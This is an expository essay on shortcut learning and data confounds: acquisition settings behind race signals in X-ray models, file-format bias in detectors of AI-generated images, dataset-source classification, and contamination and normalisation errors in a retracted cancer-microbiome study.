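Lotter's practical interest was in unequal rates of underdiagnosis, in which a model wrongly classifies an ill patient as healthy. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had found in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* that this happened more often to Black patients and to women, among others. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) report in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that Lotter reduced the gap between racial groups by choosing a separate decision threshold for each view.

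An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose a model gives higher illness scores to AP images than to PA images of equally ill people. With one threshold for everybody, it misses 10% of ill patients with AP images and 30% of those with PA images. If 70% of the ill patients in one racial group have AP images, the model misses 16% of that group. If only 40% of the ill patients in another group do, it misses 22%. The gap is six percentage points, even though the model treats both groups identically within each view. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the model misses 20% of ill patients on both, closes the gap without using anyone's race.

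The example also shows a drawback, since the first group's rate of missed illness rises from 16% to 20%. One could instead lower the PA threshold until the model missed only 10% of ill patients on both views, but then more healthy people would get false alarms.

Lotfinia and colleagues examined how much of such a gap remains when view is constant. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each pairing of nine publicly available image networks with 13 findings such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Within the Boston hospital, 107 of the models had false-alarm rates that differed significantly between racial groups. The median difference between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding. Within Stanford's collection, 54 models showed a significant difference, with a median of six. No model's AUC for disease differed significantly between racial groups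 in either hospital, though the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

When Lotfinia and colleagues compared only images from the same hospital, 114 of the 117 models showed a significant racial difference in false alarms. Matching view as well reduced this to 102, and adding age reduced it to 88. Part of that decline may come from the smaller groups, where differences are harder to detect. So view and age explain at most some of the difference, and they do not claim to know what causes the rest. Their evidence is weaker for missed illness than for false alarms, because racial differences in missed illness were rarely significant within a hospital.

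A gap in error rates also doesn't show that a diagnostic model uses race. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use their ability to recognise race, but their experiments tested only whether the ability exists. In the preprint, they trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and fitted a new classifier to its internal activity. This probe recovered race with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.86. Sutariya and Petersen ran a similar probe with a different selection of images and a different training procedure, and it reached only 0.64. They also point to work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much race information in disease models as in a network trained on ImageNet. A network trained on everyday photographs can't have learned how race relates to pneumonia, so the information in the disease models may be a by-product of processing any image in detail.

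One of Lotfinia and colleagues' controls supports this caution. They left an image network's parameters at random values, trained only the final classifier to detect disease, and found the same pattern of errors. The difference between racial groups can therefore arise even when the network has not learned to represent race.

### How much of the race signal the settings could carry

We can't tell how much of a race model's AUC a setting explains just from knowing that the setting influences the model's scores. For example, narrowing the window might raise the "Black" score of every image by the same amount, which would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. A setting helps to predict race only if it also differs between racial groups in the data.

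For view position, one can calculate how large that difference would have to be. Let p be the share of AP images in one group and q the smaller share in the other. A model that reads only the view will have an AUC of

AUC = 0.5 + (p − q)/2.

View position alone clearly does not explain the results of Gichoya and colleagues. If 70% of one group and 50% of the other have AP images, predicting the group from view position gives an AUC of 0.60. An AUC of 0.98 would require the shares to differ by 96 percentage points, with AP images for almost everyone in one group and almost nobody in the other.

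A network can combine many weak cues. If the cues were independent and each followed a bell curve of the same width in both groups, it would take about 66 cues with an AUC of 0.60 to reach an AUC of 0.98, or 16 cues with an AUC of 0.70. Window width, field of view, exposure, the make of the machine and the image-processing software could supply several such cues, but they are unlikely to be independent, since a portable machine changes most of them at once. The same calculation applies to anatomical cues, and those that Gichoya and colleagues measured each had an AUC below 0.60 on their own.

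Sutariya and Petersen provide some indirect evidence on field of view. They cropped each image to a box around the lungs before training their disease model. On images from Stanford, which the model had not trained on, the probe's AUC for race fell from 0.623 to 0.593, while the AUC for disease hardly changed (0.742 and 0.738). On images from the Boston hospital, cropping did not reduce the race information. A method that evens out local contrast had no noticeable effect at either hospital. Cropping removes parts of the body as well as variation in framing, so the small drop at Stanford may not come from the field of view.

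Acquisition settings contribute to the race signal, and adjusting for view reduces a harmful difference in diagnosis. But these experiments do not show how much of the signal comes from the body and how much from the machine. Most of the gap between 0.65, the best result from recorded patient characteristics, and 0.98 remains unexplained.

### Beer and refried beans

Networks that predict race from X-rays may have found an anatomical difference that nobody has noticed. This explanation is much less plausible for the models in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research* (2024), which Hill and colleagues trained to predict from knee X-rays whether a patient avoids beer or refried beans. They used a ResNet18, a small standard image network. Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer* reports that the data were more than 25,000 X-rays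 from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large study of knee disease funded by the US government.

Medical Independent (2025) quotes the paper's AUCs as 0.63 for refried beans and 0.73 for beer. Neither model is accurate enough to be useful for an individual, but both do much better than guessing. If eating beans leaves no trace in the knee, the models must have used something else that varies with diet.

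*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, an account from the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, reports that the models could use differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Hill's team was also able to train a model to predict the year in which an X-ray was taken. None of these has a direct connection with diet, but people who live near different clinics may eat differently, and each clinic has its own machines.

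The formula for view position also applies here if we imagine just two clinics. A model that recognised only the clinic would reach an AUC of 0.63 if 63% of people who avoid beans and 37% of people who eat them attended the first clinic. For beer, the shares would have to be about 73% and 27%. The split for beans is a fairly ordinary regional difference, and a smaller one would be enough if the network also picked up the year or the machine. An AUC of 0.98, as in the race result, cannot arise so easily.

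Beer is a less clear-cut example than beans. Men drink more beer than women on average and tend to have larger knees, so recognising sex from the bones could account for part of the model's 0.73. The prediction would then rely on real anatomy, but it would still be wrong to conclude that beer affects the knee. Testing that would require comparing drinkers and abstainers of the same sex who attended the same clinic.

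Hill and colleagues tried to remove the shortcuts, with little success. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when they prevented a model from learning one cue, it would learn another that it had previously ignored. This limits what researchers can infer from ruling out explanations one at a time. If two cues each suffice, the model can use whichever one remains, so the AUC stays high when either is removed. A researcher who reads the two tests separately would wrongly conclude that neither cue matters.

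This objection applies wherever Gichoya and colleagues retrained a model after removing a cue, as they did with bone density. A high AUC after the change shows that bright bone is not necessary for predicting race, but not that the original network ignored it. Their combined model, which used age, sex, diagnoses and body build, partly addresses the problem, but it did not include machine settings.

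The site where an image was taken is a familiar confound in this field. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for COVID-19 that had learned which institution an image came from, and Zech and colleagues found the same with pneumonia. Those models were meant to detect lung disease from images of the lungs, so it was natural to assume that they had found the disease. A similar assumption is less natural when a model predicts from a knee X-ray whether the patient eats beans, because knees have no obvious connection to diet.

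### Anatomy, acquisition or both

The best argument for anatomy is that the race result is strong and holds widely. The networks succeeded with X-rays of chests, necks, hands and breasts, at several hospitals, and when the researchers used a single type of machine. It is hard to think of one habit of technicians that would appear in all of these. But nobody has identified the anatomy. The bodily differences measured so far do not explain the result, and an unmeasured machine setting could explain it as well as an unmeasured bodily difference could.

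As an explanation, image acquisition has the advantage that its contribution is at least partly known. View position can be read from a file's records, and it varies with illness and probably with access to care. *RadDiff* (2026) favours this explanation. It describes a system that puts the differences between two sets of X-rays into words, and applies it to images of White and Asian patients. A network trained on 15,000 X-rays underdiagnosed the Asian patients relative to the White ones, which the paper attributes to contextual cues instead of anatomy. That conclusion seems too strong for the method, because the network may not have used the differences that the system found.

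Both factors probably contribute, and it may be impossible to separate them completely. Technicians often increase the exposure and widen the frame for larger patients, so these settings can carry information about the body. Correcting for them could then remove some anatomy along with the artefact. A hospital may also use portable machines more for one group because its members arrive sicker or later. View position would then be an artefact in a study of how bodies differ, but important evidence in a study of unequal care.

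A plausible biological explanation adds little evidence about what a model has learned. Bone density seemed a good explanation for the race models' results, since earlier research had documented a racial difference and X-rays show bone well. Yet the networks did almost as well after Gichoya and colleagues suppressed the brightest parts of the image. The bean models had the same kind of support as the race models, an AUC above 0.5 on a held-out set, and they also came with heat maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls spurious. The two cases differ mainly in how easily a reader can think of a mechanism. Background knowledge is a good reason to test one hypothesis before another, but it does not show what produced a particular model's score. Hill says that when researchers use models to discover new patterns in medicine, "the burden of proof just goes way up".

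For race, a more informative comparison would use patients who have had both kinds of chest X-ray, such as an AP image in intensive care and a PA image after recovery, because the patient's race and skeleton are the same in both. If a model's race score changed consistently with the view, the cause would have to be the illness or how the image was taken. If the score stayed the same across views, machines and years, there would be a much stronger case that the model was detecting something in the body, even if nobody had yet identified it.

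## Real and generated images: when the file format gives the answer

File format is an easier confound to test than the view position of an X-ray, because anyone can save a photograph in another format without changing the scene. It has caused particular trouble for detectors of AI-generated images, which are classifiers trained on a mixture of photographs and generated pictures. The photographs usually come from the web as JPEG files, while researchers usually save the generated pictures as PNG, which keeps every pixel exactly. A detector can therefore score well by recognising JPEG. A pattern that the generator itself produces, such as a faint checkerboard, is a legitimate clue, because the detector is meant to find traces of the generator.

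### What JPEG leaves in the pixels

JPEG makes files smaller by discarding detail that people hardly notice. The software separates an image's brightness from its colour and cuts each into blocks of 8 × 8 values. It then rewrites each block's 64 values as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient gives the strength of one fixed pattern, from a uniform tone to waves that alternate between light and dark at almost every pixel. Adding up the patterns at these strengths reproduces the block, so this step discards almost nothing.

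The loss comes from rounding. The software divides each coefficient c by a step size q, rounds the result to a whole number and stores only that number. A program that opens the file multiplies by q again:

restored c = q × round(c / q)

With a step of 12, a coefficient of 50 is decoded as 48, and a coefficient of 5 as 0. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, which the eye sees less well, and the quality setting scales all the steps. In the most widely used software, the steps for brightness run from 1 to 10 at quality 96 and from 8 to 97 at quality 60.

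In the opened JPEG image, the finest detail is weaker or missing, and the coefficients cluster at multiples of the step size. The software rounds each block separately, so neighbouring blocks don't quite match at their edges, leaving a faint grid with lines every eight pixels. People can't see these traces at quality 96, but they are present in the pixel values, which are all that a neural network receives. Saving the opened image as PNG preserves them.

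### Photographs as JPEG, generated images as PNG

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) compared the files in six datasets used to train detectors of generated images. In all six, the generated images were PNG files, and most or all of the photographs had been compressed as JPEGs. The makers of one dataset had saved their photographs again as PNG files, so the file formats matched, but the pixels still showed the effects of JPEG compression.

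They ran their experiments on GenImage, one of the largest of these datasets. It combines photographs from ImageNet with a similar number of images from eight generators. Most of the photographs have a JPEG quality of 96 and measure around 450 pixels on each side, though their sizes vary widely. Each generator produces square images of a single size: 1,024 pixels for Midjourney, 512 for Wukong and two versions of Stable Diffusion, 256 for three others and 128 for BigGAN.

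In the standard GenImage test, researchers train a detector on one generator's images and test it on all eight. The baseline detector, a common image network called ResNet50, was almost perfect on the generator it had trained on and poor on many of the others. When Grommelt and colleagues compressed the generated test images, accuracy fell steeply even at JPEG quality 95, because the detectors classified many of them as photographs. Compression might also destroy the generators' own traces, so this result alone does not show that the detectors relied on JPEG.

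Photographs have no such traces to destroy, so the group repeated the test with uncompressed photographs of faces from the FFHQ collection. A detector trained on Midjourney images classified 80.45% of them correctly. Compressing the same photographs at quality 95 raised this to 94.84%, and at quality 60 it reached 100%. Compression therefore pushes the detector towards "photograph" whatever the picture shows. The detector may be responding to the grid or to the missing detail, and the test does not show which, but both come from how the files were saved.

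Size could provide a second clue. ResNet50 resizes every image to 224 × 224 pixels, so a 450-pixel photograph shrinks by half, while a 256-pixel generated image barely shrinks. The amount of shrinking affects the fine detail. Grommelt and colleagues took detectors trained on images with matching compression and tested them on photographs of many sizes. The BigGAN detector made most of its mistakes on very small photographs, and the Midjourney detector did worse on large ones. Both were more likely to label a photograph as generated if its size was close to that of the generated images in their training data. The Stable Diffusion detector showed no clear trend, perhaps because its 512-pixel generated training images were about as large as most of the photographs.

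### Matching the files

To remove the format clue, Grommelt and colleagues kept only photographs of quality 96 and compressed an equal number of generated images to the same quality. Detectors trained on these files were much less sensitive to compression. On test images compressed at quality 95, average accuracy rose from 53.91% to 67.17%, where guessing gives 50%. At quality 60, it rose only from 50.58% to 55.07%.

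They then matched image size. They used the three generators with 512-pixel images and only those photographs with both sides between 450 and 550 pixels. They included equal numbers of photographs and generated images for each ImageNet class, so that the two groups showed the same kinds of object, and cropped every image to 450 pixels before resizing it. Selecting images this way reduced the training data from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

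With less than a quarter of the data, ResNet50's average accuracy across the generators rose from 71.68% to 82.74%. Swin-T, a newer network, improved from 74.09% to 85.83%. Accuracy fell on generators with the same image size as the training data. For example, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about seven points on Wukong, which suggests that the original test had overstated how well they transferred. Since ResNet50's overall average still rose by 11 points, it must have gained more than 15 points on average on the five generators with other image sizes.

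Matching the format helped even with unfamiliar generators, which is somewhat surprising. Every part of GenImage has the same mismatch between JPEG and PNG, so a detector that relied on it should have done well throughout. Grommelt and colleagues suggest two explanations. A detector without the shortcut may have to learn traces of generation that more generators share. Or generators trained on JPEG photographs may reproduce JPEG's traces, in which case the original detectors had learned to distinguish real JPEG traces from one generator's version of them. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

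Matching the format alone improved transfer only marginally, so most of the 11 points came with the second step. That step also balanced the classes and changed how the detector cropped images in training and testing, so the gain doesn't show how much harm the size clue alone had done. The FFHQ test is better evidence that the original detectors used a shortcut, because only the compression changed.

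A simpler check for a trained detector is to report its results separately for test sets with compressed photographs and those with uncompressed ones, as *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) does. In the uncompressed sets, the generated images are uncompressed too, so a detector gains nothing by recognising JPEG.

### Remaking the photographs

Files with the same format and size can still differ in content. GenImage used ImageNet's class names as prompts, but Stable Diffusion had learned from LAION, a web collection. As Grommelt and colleagues acknowledged, a detector could use the difference in style between LAION and ImageNet to tell real images from generated ones. Several groups have since made each generated training image from a particular photograph, so that both show the same thing.

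Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, note that file format has been a problem in this kind of research since at least 2013, when someone noticed that a dataset of tampered photographs used different JPEG qualities for tampered and untouched images. Their method, B-Free, uses Stable Diffusion 2.1 to regenerate 51,517 photographs with the same content.

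When the generated training images shared only a text description with the photographs, the detector's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on photographs and on generated images, was 61.9%. It rose to 80.7% when the generated training images were photographs passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Full regeneration gave 81.4%, and adding versions with replaced objects or backgrounds and other alterations brought it to 96.4%. The AUC changed much less, from 0.935 with text descriptions to 0.946 with rebuilt photographs. The first detector was thus already good at ranking generated images above photographs, but its threshold was in the wrong place for many of the test images.

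On a version of GenImage with matched compression, B-Free scored 89.3%, while 15 other detectors scored between 39.6% and 79.0%. Many of the others had trained on images from much older generators, so the gap is not all due to file formats. Guillaro and colleagues also retrained one of the other detectors, RINE, on their own images, and its accuracy on other test sets rose from 65.0% to 83.2%. On the FakeInversion test set, however, B-Free scored 86.2% and an older detector scored 96.1%.

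Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that rebuilding a photograph with an autoencoder can reintroduce a trace of the file format. The photographs had little fine detail, probably because of JPEG compression, and the autoencoder added some. The copies looked identical to the originals, but an existing detector classified 93% of them as generated. This rate dropped sharply when the researchers removed a small part of the finest detail from the copies.

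Chen and colleagues argue that B-Free overlooks the difference in file format between photographs and generated images. Guillaro and colleagues, who developed B-Free, did compress images at random during training, but Grommelt and colleagues had already explained why this is only a partial remedy. A photograph that started as a JPEG is compressed twice and a generated image only once, and the second compression leaves its own traces. Chen and colleagues instead replace the coefficients that encode the finest detail in the generated copy with those of the original photograph, then blend the two images in a random proportion. This method would also remove any traces that generators themselves leave in the finest detail.

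Enough evidence seems to remain to detect generated images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, trained a detector on the same kind of pairs. They mixed patches of each photograph with patches of its copy and trained the detector on how a patch's score changed when its source changed. The detector averaged 96.40% balanced accuracy on eight standard benchmarks and 93.74% on three collections gathered from the web. The web collections are probably the more convincing test, because social networks often compress and resize both real and generated uploads.

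These detectors were still trained on a narrow range of generated images. The copies in Wang and colleagues' training data all come from the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, and *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) warns that a single source covers only some of the traces generators leave. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on generators that work completely differently. *REALIS* (2026) offers a broader collection of 8.8 million generated images from 42 sources, 12 of them closed models.

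*A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) suggests how hard detection can be when an image's content is no longer a clue. Its generated images were made from the captions of its photographs, and a ResNet50 scored 0.80. In GenImage, the same architecture was nearly perfect on images from the generator it had trained on. The comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in other ways.

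### Which dataset did the photograph come from?

A network can also recognise the source of a photograph when every image is real. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network to identify which collection a photograph came from. They used three large, varied collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, from the web at large; and DataComp, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After training on a million images from each, the network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could look through the training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

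As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. A network could memorise which sample each training image belonged to, but its accuracy on new images was about 33%, which is chance level. The real datasets must therefore differ in some regular way.

That difference could be in how people stored the images. Liu and He tested this by corrupting all the training and test images so that traces of JPEG compression or reduced colour would largely disappear.

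| Corruption of all images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Strong random changes of colour | 80.2% |
| Strong random noise | 75.1% |
| Strong blur | 78.1% |
| Reduction to 64 × 64 pixels | 78.4% |
| Reduction to 32 × 32 pixels | 68.4% |

The last row is the hardest to explain by JPEG compression. If a photograph was originally 500 pixels high, each pixel of the 32 × 32 version averages an area at least 13 pixels across, which is wider than a JPEG block. Little of the block grid could survive this averaging, yet accuracy was twice the chance level. Liu and He concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces.

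### Storage or selection

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that these corruptions leave traces of the images' original sizes, which typically differ between the three collections. Liu and He's network received crops of equal size, but shrinking a large photograph and enlarging a small one affect the pixels differently. Saleknia and Sabokrou gave a trained network 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures of 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and it assigned 808 to DataComp. With 640-pixel textures, a size more typical of CC, it assigned 510 to CC.

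So the network can use image size, but the textures do not show how much it relies on size in a real photograph, because they contained nothing else it could use. In another test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 pixels and enlarged it again, which reduced accuracy from 84.21% to 70.91%. But this removes real detail as well as traces of resizing. A dominant role for resizing is also hard to reconcile with the 78.4% accuracy that Liu and He obtained at 64 × 64 pixels, although they had a hundred times as many training images.

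The strongest evidence that the collections differ in content comes from Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They used one model to write a one-sentence caption for every image and trained another to name the collection from the caption alone. The second model was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 82.0% for their network on the images themselves. JPEG compression and resizing can affect a caption only if they change what the captioning model writes. A model given maps that showed only the type of object at each point was right 69.8% of the time. YFCC has many outdoor scenes, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

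Zeng and colleagues also passed the images through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder to suppress traces of how they were stored. Accuracy fell only to 77.4%, so they inferred that such traces matter less than content. This is weaker evidence than the captions, because an autoencoder that reproduces a photograph closely may also reproduce the blur left by enlarging a small image.

Saleknia and Sabokrou isolated content differently. They described each image with DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and had a program sort the descriptions into three groups without source labels. The groups matched the three collections for only 46.95% of images, and they conclude that content differs much less than Liu and He's accuracy implies. But the program groups images by their largest differences, such as those between a portrait and a landscape. Collections that contain both in different proportions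 would not form separate groups, even though a classifier could use the proportions to guess the source.

They had good reason not to train a classifier on these descriptions. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose image networks record traces of JPEG compression and even of the camera model. DINOv2 also records traces of processing. When Saleknia and Sabokrou increased the resolution of DataComp images with software, a simple probe on DINOv2's output distinguished the altered images from the originals 76.61% of the time.

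The collections evidently differ in both content and storage, and nobody has established how much each contributes to the 84.7%. Saving every image in the same way would remove much of the storage difference, but one collection would still come from Flickr users and another from a crawl of web pages. For someone who wants to learn what the visual world looks like, that choice of source is as much a data artefact as a JPEG grid, but fixing it requires collecting different images.

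The choice of image source can also affect a detector of generated images. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of the three collections, and a network correctly identified the collection behind 77.6% of the generated images. A generator therefore reproduces much of what is distinctive about its training data. A detector trained on ImageNet photographs and the output of a generator trained on LAION may partly learn to distinguish ImageNet from LAION, even when every file has the same format and size.

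## Cancer microbes: a signature produced by the cleaning of the data

Researchers could remove the format clue from the image datasets by compressing every picture in the same way. Biologists can't do anything similar with a tumour that a laboratory sequenced ten years ago, so they usually adjust the measurements instead. In this step, called batch correction, they estimate how the measurements from one laboratory or machine differ from the rest and remove that difference. Critics of a well-known study of bacteria in tumours argued that its batch correction had created patterns that the researchers then reported as a discovery.

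### Microbial DNA in tumours

*Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach* (Poore, Kopylova and colleagues, 2020) searched for microbial DNA in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from the tumours, blood and healthy tissue of thousands of cancer patients. TCGA was created to study human genes, but a sample would also contain DNA from any microbes in the tissue. Sequencing machines record DNA in short pieces called reads.

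They counted reads from 1,993 genera (groups of related species) in 17,625 samples from 33 types of cancer, and trained classifiers to identify each type from the counts. They reported a distinctive microbial signature for 32 of the 33 types, and most of the classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate. For 20 types, they could also identify the cancer from microbial DNA in patients' blood. In a separate test on blood plasma, they distinguished 69 healthy people from 100 patients with prostate, lung or skin cancer. These results suggested a new kind of blood test, and the study was central to the founding of the company Micronoma, according to Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024).

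Poore and colleagues knew that contamination was a danger, and their strictest filter discarded up to 92.3% of the sequence data. In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) were still suspicious because many of the classifiers relied on microbes that nobody had found in people, including some from the ocean, plants or extreme environments. The classifier for adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, relied most on Hepandensovirus, which infects shrimp.

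They accepted that an implausible microbe did not invalidate the findings, but it gave them a reason to compare the classifiers' inputs with the original counts. They concluded that there were two separate errors, one in the counting and one in the normalisation.

### Human DNA counted as bacteria

Almost all the DNA in a tumour sample is human. TCGA had already compared the reads with a reference copy of the human genome, and Poore and colleagues searched for microbes among the reads that did not match. This comparison misses many human reads. Gihawi and colleagues took the unmatched reads from 1,255 samples of bladder, breast, and head and neck cancer and compared them with a newer, complete human genome. They found an average of 1.4 to 3.3 million more human reads per sample, depending on the cancer.

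Poore and colleagues then used Kraken to assign each remaining read to a microbe. Kraken looks for exact matches of at least 31 letters in a database of genomes. Their database held almost 60,000 microbial genomes but not the human one. Many of the bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts assembled from fragments. Such drafts sometimes include stray pieces of human DNA labelled as bacterial. Kraken would classify a human read that matched one of these pieces as bacterial, because the database had no human genome to match it to instead.

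In 156 bladder-cancer samples, Poore and colleagues had found an average of about 560,000 reads from Streptococcus, 411,000 from Mycobacterium and 241,000 from Staphylococcus. The re-analysis found averages of 36, 6 and 266. However, Gihawi and colleagues had changed two things at once. They removed more human reads beforehand, and they used a database that contained the human genome and, for bacteria, only complete genomes.

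Gihawi and colleagues tested the effect of the database on reads from a single bladder tumour. They took about 12 million reads that had not matched the human reference and compared them with a database of 10,270 Streptococcus genomes, including drafts. Kraken assigned 1,434,287 pairs of reads to Streptococcus, and 98.1% of these also matched the complete human genome. When they added the human genome to the database and ran the same reads again, the number of pairs assigned to Streptococcus fell to 10,792. When they used only complete bacterial genomes, one Streptococcus read remained.

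Many of the original researchers replied in Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They searched their old database and found human sequences in only 583 of 59,963 genomes, or about 1%. They attributed the lower counts mainly to the newer human genome, which did not exist during the original work. Using the critics' database, they showed that the extra filtering alone reduced microbial counts by a factor of about 25 on average.

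The 1% still matters, because a few contaminated genomes can match a huge number of reads. Ge, Lu and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024) that the stray human pieces are most often repeats, sequences that occur many times in our DNA. One copy in one bacterial genome can match tens or even hundreds of thousands of reads from a typical sample. They found an extreme case of the same problem in a related study of fungi. More than 54 million reads from one sample matched the genome of the fungus *Trichosporon asahii*, and 99.99% of them matched the same 80 letters. Most of that stretch was a synthetic sequence that laboratories use to prepare DNA for sequencing.

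The point about the newer human genome is a fair defence of Poore and colleagues, given what they could have known in 2020. It does not make the counts correct, because the reads that the newer genome removes match human DNA.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues had a better argument about the classifiers, which did about as well after they deleted all 145 genera with at least one contaminated genome. This suggests that the contaminated genomes they had identified were not essential, although the list was probably incomplete. When they developed a more sensitive search and tried it on two other databases, it found more than twice as many contaminated genomes as the method they had used here.

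For miscounted human DNA to explain why a classifier could recognise a cancer, the false reads would have to vary with the type of cancer, which is quite possible. In the samples that Gihawi and colleagues checked, the average read was 67 letters long for bladder cancer, 83 for head and neck cancer and 98 for breast cancer. TCGA had also used different versions of the human reference genome at different dates. Either difference could affect how many human reads escape the filter and match a contaminated genome.

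### Zeros that became labels

Poore and colleagues trained their classifiers on counts normalised with Voom-SNM, a two-stage method intended to remove differences between sequencing centres and other technical effects. Gihawi and colleagues compared the values before and after this normalisation.

Only one of the 17,625 samples had any reads from Hepandensovirus. It had two, and it was not one of the 79 adrenocortical cancer samples. After normalisation, however, 71 of those 79 had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower. A classifier could therefore find 90% of the adrenocortical cancers with a single cut-off and mislabel fewer than 1% of the other samples.

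Gihawi and colleagues print this rule with a "greater than" sign, which must be a mistake. As printed, it would leave out the 71 samples and select almost all the others. The error count they give is correct only if the rule selects values less than or equal to 3.078874655, and their figure has an inset that enlarges the small values.

In the model for head and neck cancer, the most important microbe was Mulikevirus. Its count was zero in all 906 samples, but after normalisation the 70 samples of healthy tissue had lower values than any of the tumours, and 38 of the 70 had the same value.

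To test how accurately a classifier could perform using such patterns, Gihawi and colleagues selected a part of the table in which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original training code on 12,803 tumours and 66 genera. The resulting classifiers correctly classified a median of 94% of tumours of the target type and 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 types of cancer, they did at least as well as the published classifiers.

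Testing on held-out samples would not have exposed this. The normalisation produced one table for all the samples, so the held-out tumours could have the same distinctive values as the training tumours.

### How one zero can differ from another

It may seem strange that a formula can turn identical counts into different numbers. The first stage of the normalisation, voom, comes from research on gene activity. Law, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *voom*, convert each count to a logarithm of reads per million, and add half a read to every count because zero has no logarithm. *voomDDA*, a later method based on theirs, gives the formula as

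value = log₂((r + 0.5) / (R + 1) × 10⁶)

where r is the number of reads for one microbe in a sample and R is the sample's total across all microbes. Here are three invented samples:

| Reads from the microbe (r) | Total reads (R) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | −1.0 |
| 0 | 8,000,000 | −4.0 |
| 4 | 8,000,000 | −0.8 |

The first two samples both have a count of zero, but their values are three units apart. The first sample's value is also much closer to that of the third, which does contain the microbe. Giving the two zeros different values is statistically defensible, because finding nothing among eight million reads is stronger evidence of absence than finding nothing among one million. But if one centre sequenced adrenal tumours with few reads and another sequenced lung tumours with many, the value for an absent microbe would distinguish the two cancers.

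The formula alone can't explain the Hepandensovirus values, because totals vary from sample to sample and it would give the 71 samples many slightly different values instead of one. The second stage, which adjusts for technical differences, is a more likely source. Suppose the software estimates that one centre's values are two units too high and lowers them all by two, including those for microbes that were never there. If those empty entries used to match the other centres', they are now two units lower. If the centre handled nearly all the adrenal tumours, the lower value identifies them, even though the software had no access to the diagnoses.

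This too is only an illustration. Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know exactly where the normalisation went wrong, but suggest that information about the cancers may have leaked in during its second stage. A reader's comment below the Retraction Watch article offers a more specific explanation, though it has not been peer reviewed. According to the comment, the published code marked 191 genera for removal because they had too few reads, but 58 of them, including Hepandensovirus, remained in the final data and disturbed the calculation. *voomDDA* does recommend removing features with zero or very low counts first.

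The necessary imbalance between centres did exist. Sepich-Poore and colleagues acknowledge that cancer types were unevenly represented at both the sequencing centres and the hospitals that supplied the samples. In one of their analyses of RNA from a Canadian centre, about half of the tumours were of a single type.

### What the comparison within centres can show

Sepich-Poore and colleagues stress that they never used cancer type as an input to the normalisation. They accept that information about it could in theory have entered indirectly, through the centre or the hospital, but argue that the effect was too small to matter.

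To test this, they trained separate classifiers on the raw and the normalised counts within each of seven sequencing centres. The two kinds of classifier had equivalent AUCs in every comparison and relied on similar genera. ConQuR, a batch correction designed for microbiome data, gave much the same results. They also repeated the analysis using only 184 genera that an independent study had found in tumours after extensive checks for contamination. When they shuffled the labels or the counts, the AUCs fell, as expected.

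These results are good evidence that the raw counts contain information about the type of cancer. Normalisation can't have produced the raw-count results, and differences between centres can't explain a classifier's success at a single centre. So the strongest version of the criticism, that the signatures came entirely from the normalisation, is probably wrong.

The test is much less informative about the published classifiers, which learned from all the centres together. If the normalisation gave each centre's zeros their own value, that value would be constant within a centre and could not affect a classifier there. Sepich-Poore and colleagues could therefore have obtained equivalent results within every centre even if the normalisation had inflated the combined classifiers' accuracy. The within-hospital AUC in the two-hospital example had the same limitation.

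We also can't tell from the comparison what information the raw counts contain. Much of what the original table listed as bacterial was human DNA, and training on the same miscounted reads before and after normalisation can't correct that. Even correct bacterial counts may reflect the sample's history rather than the tumour. Samples at one sequencing centre came from different hospitals, which specialised to some extent in different cancers. A model could use bacteria from a surgeon's skin or a bottle of reagent to identify the hospital, and so predict the cancer, much as a model can identify a clinic from its X-ray equipment.

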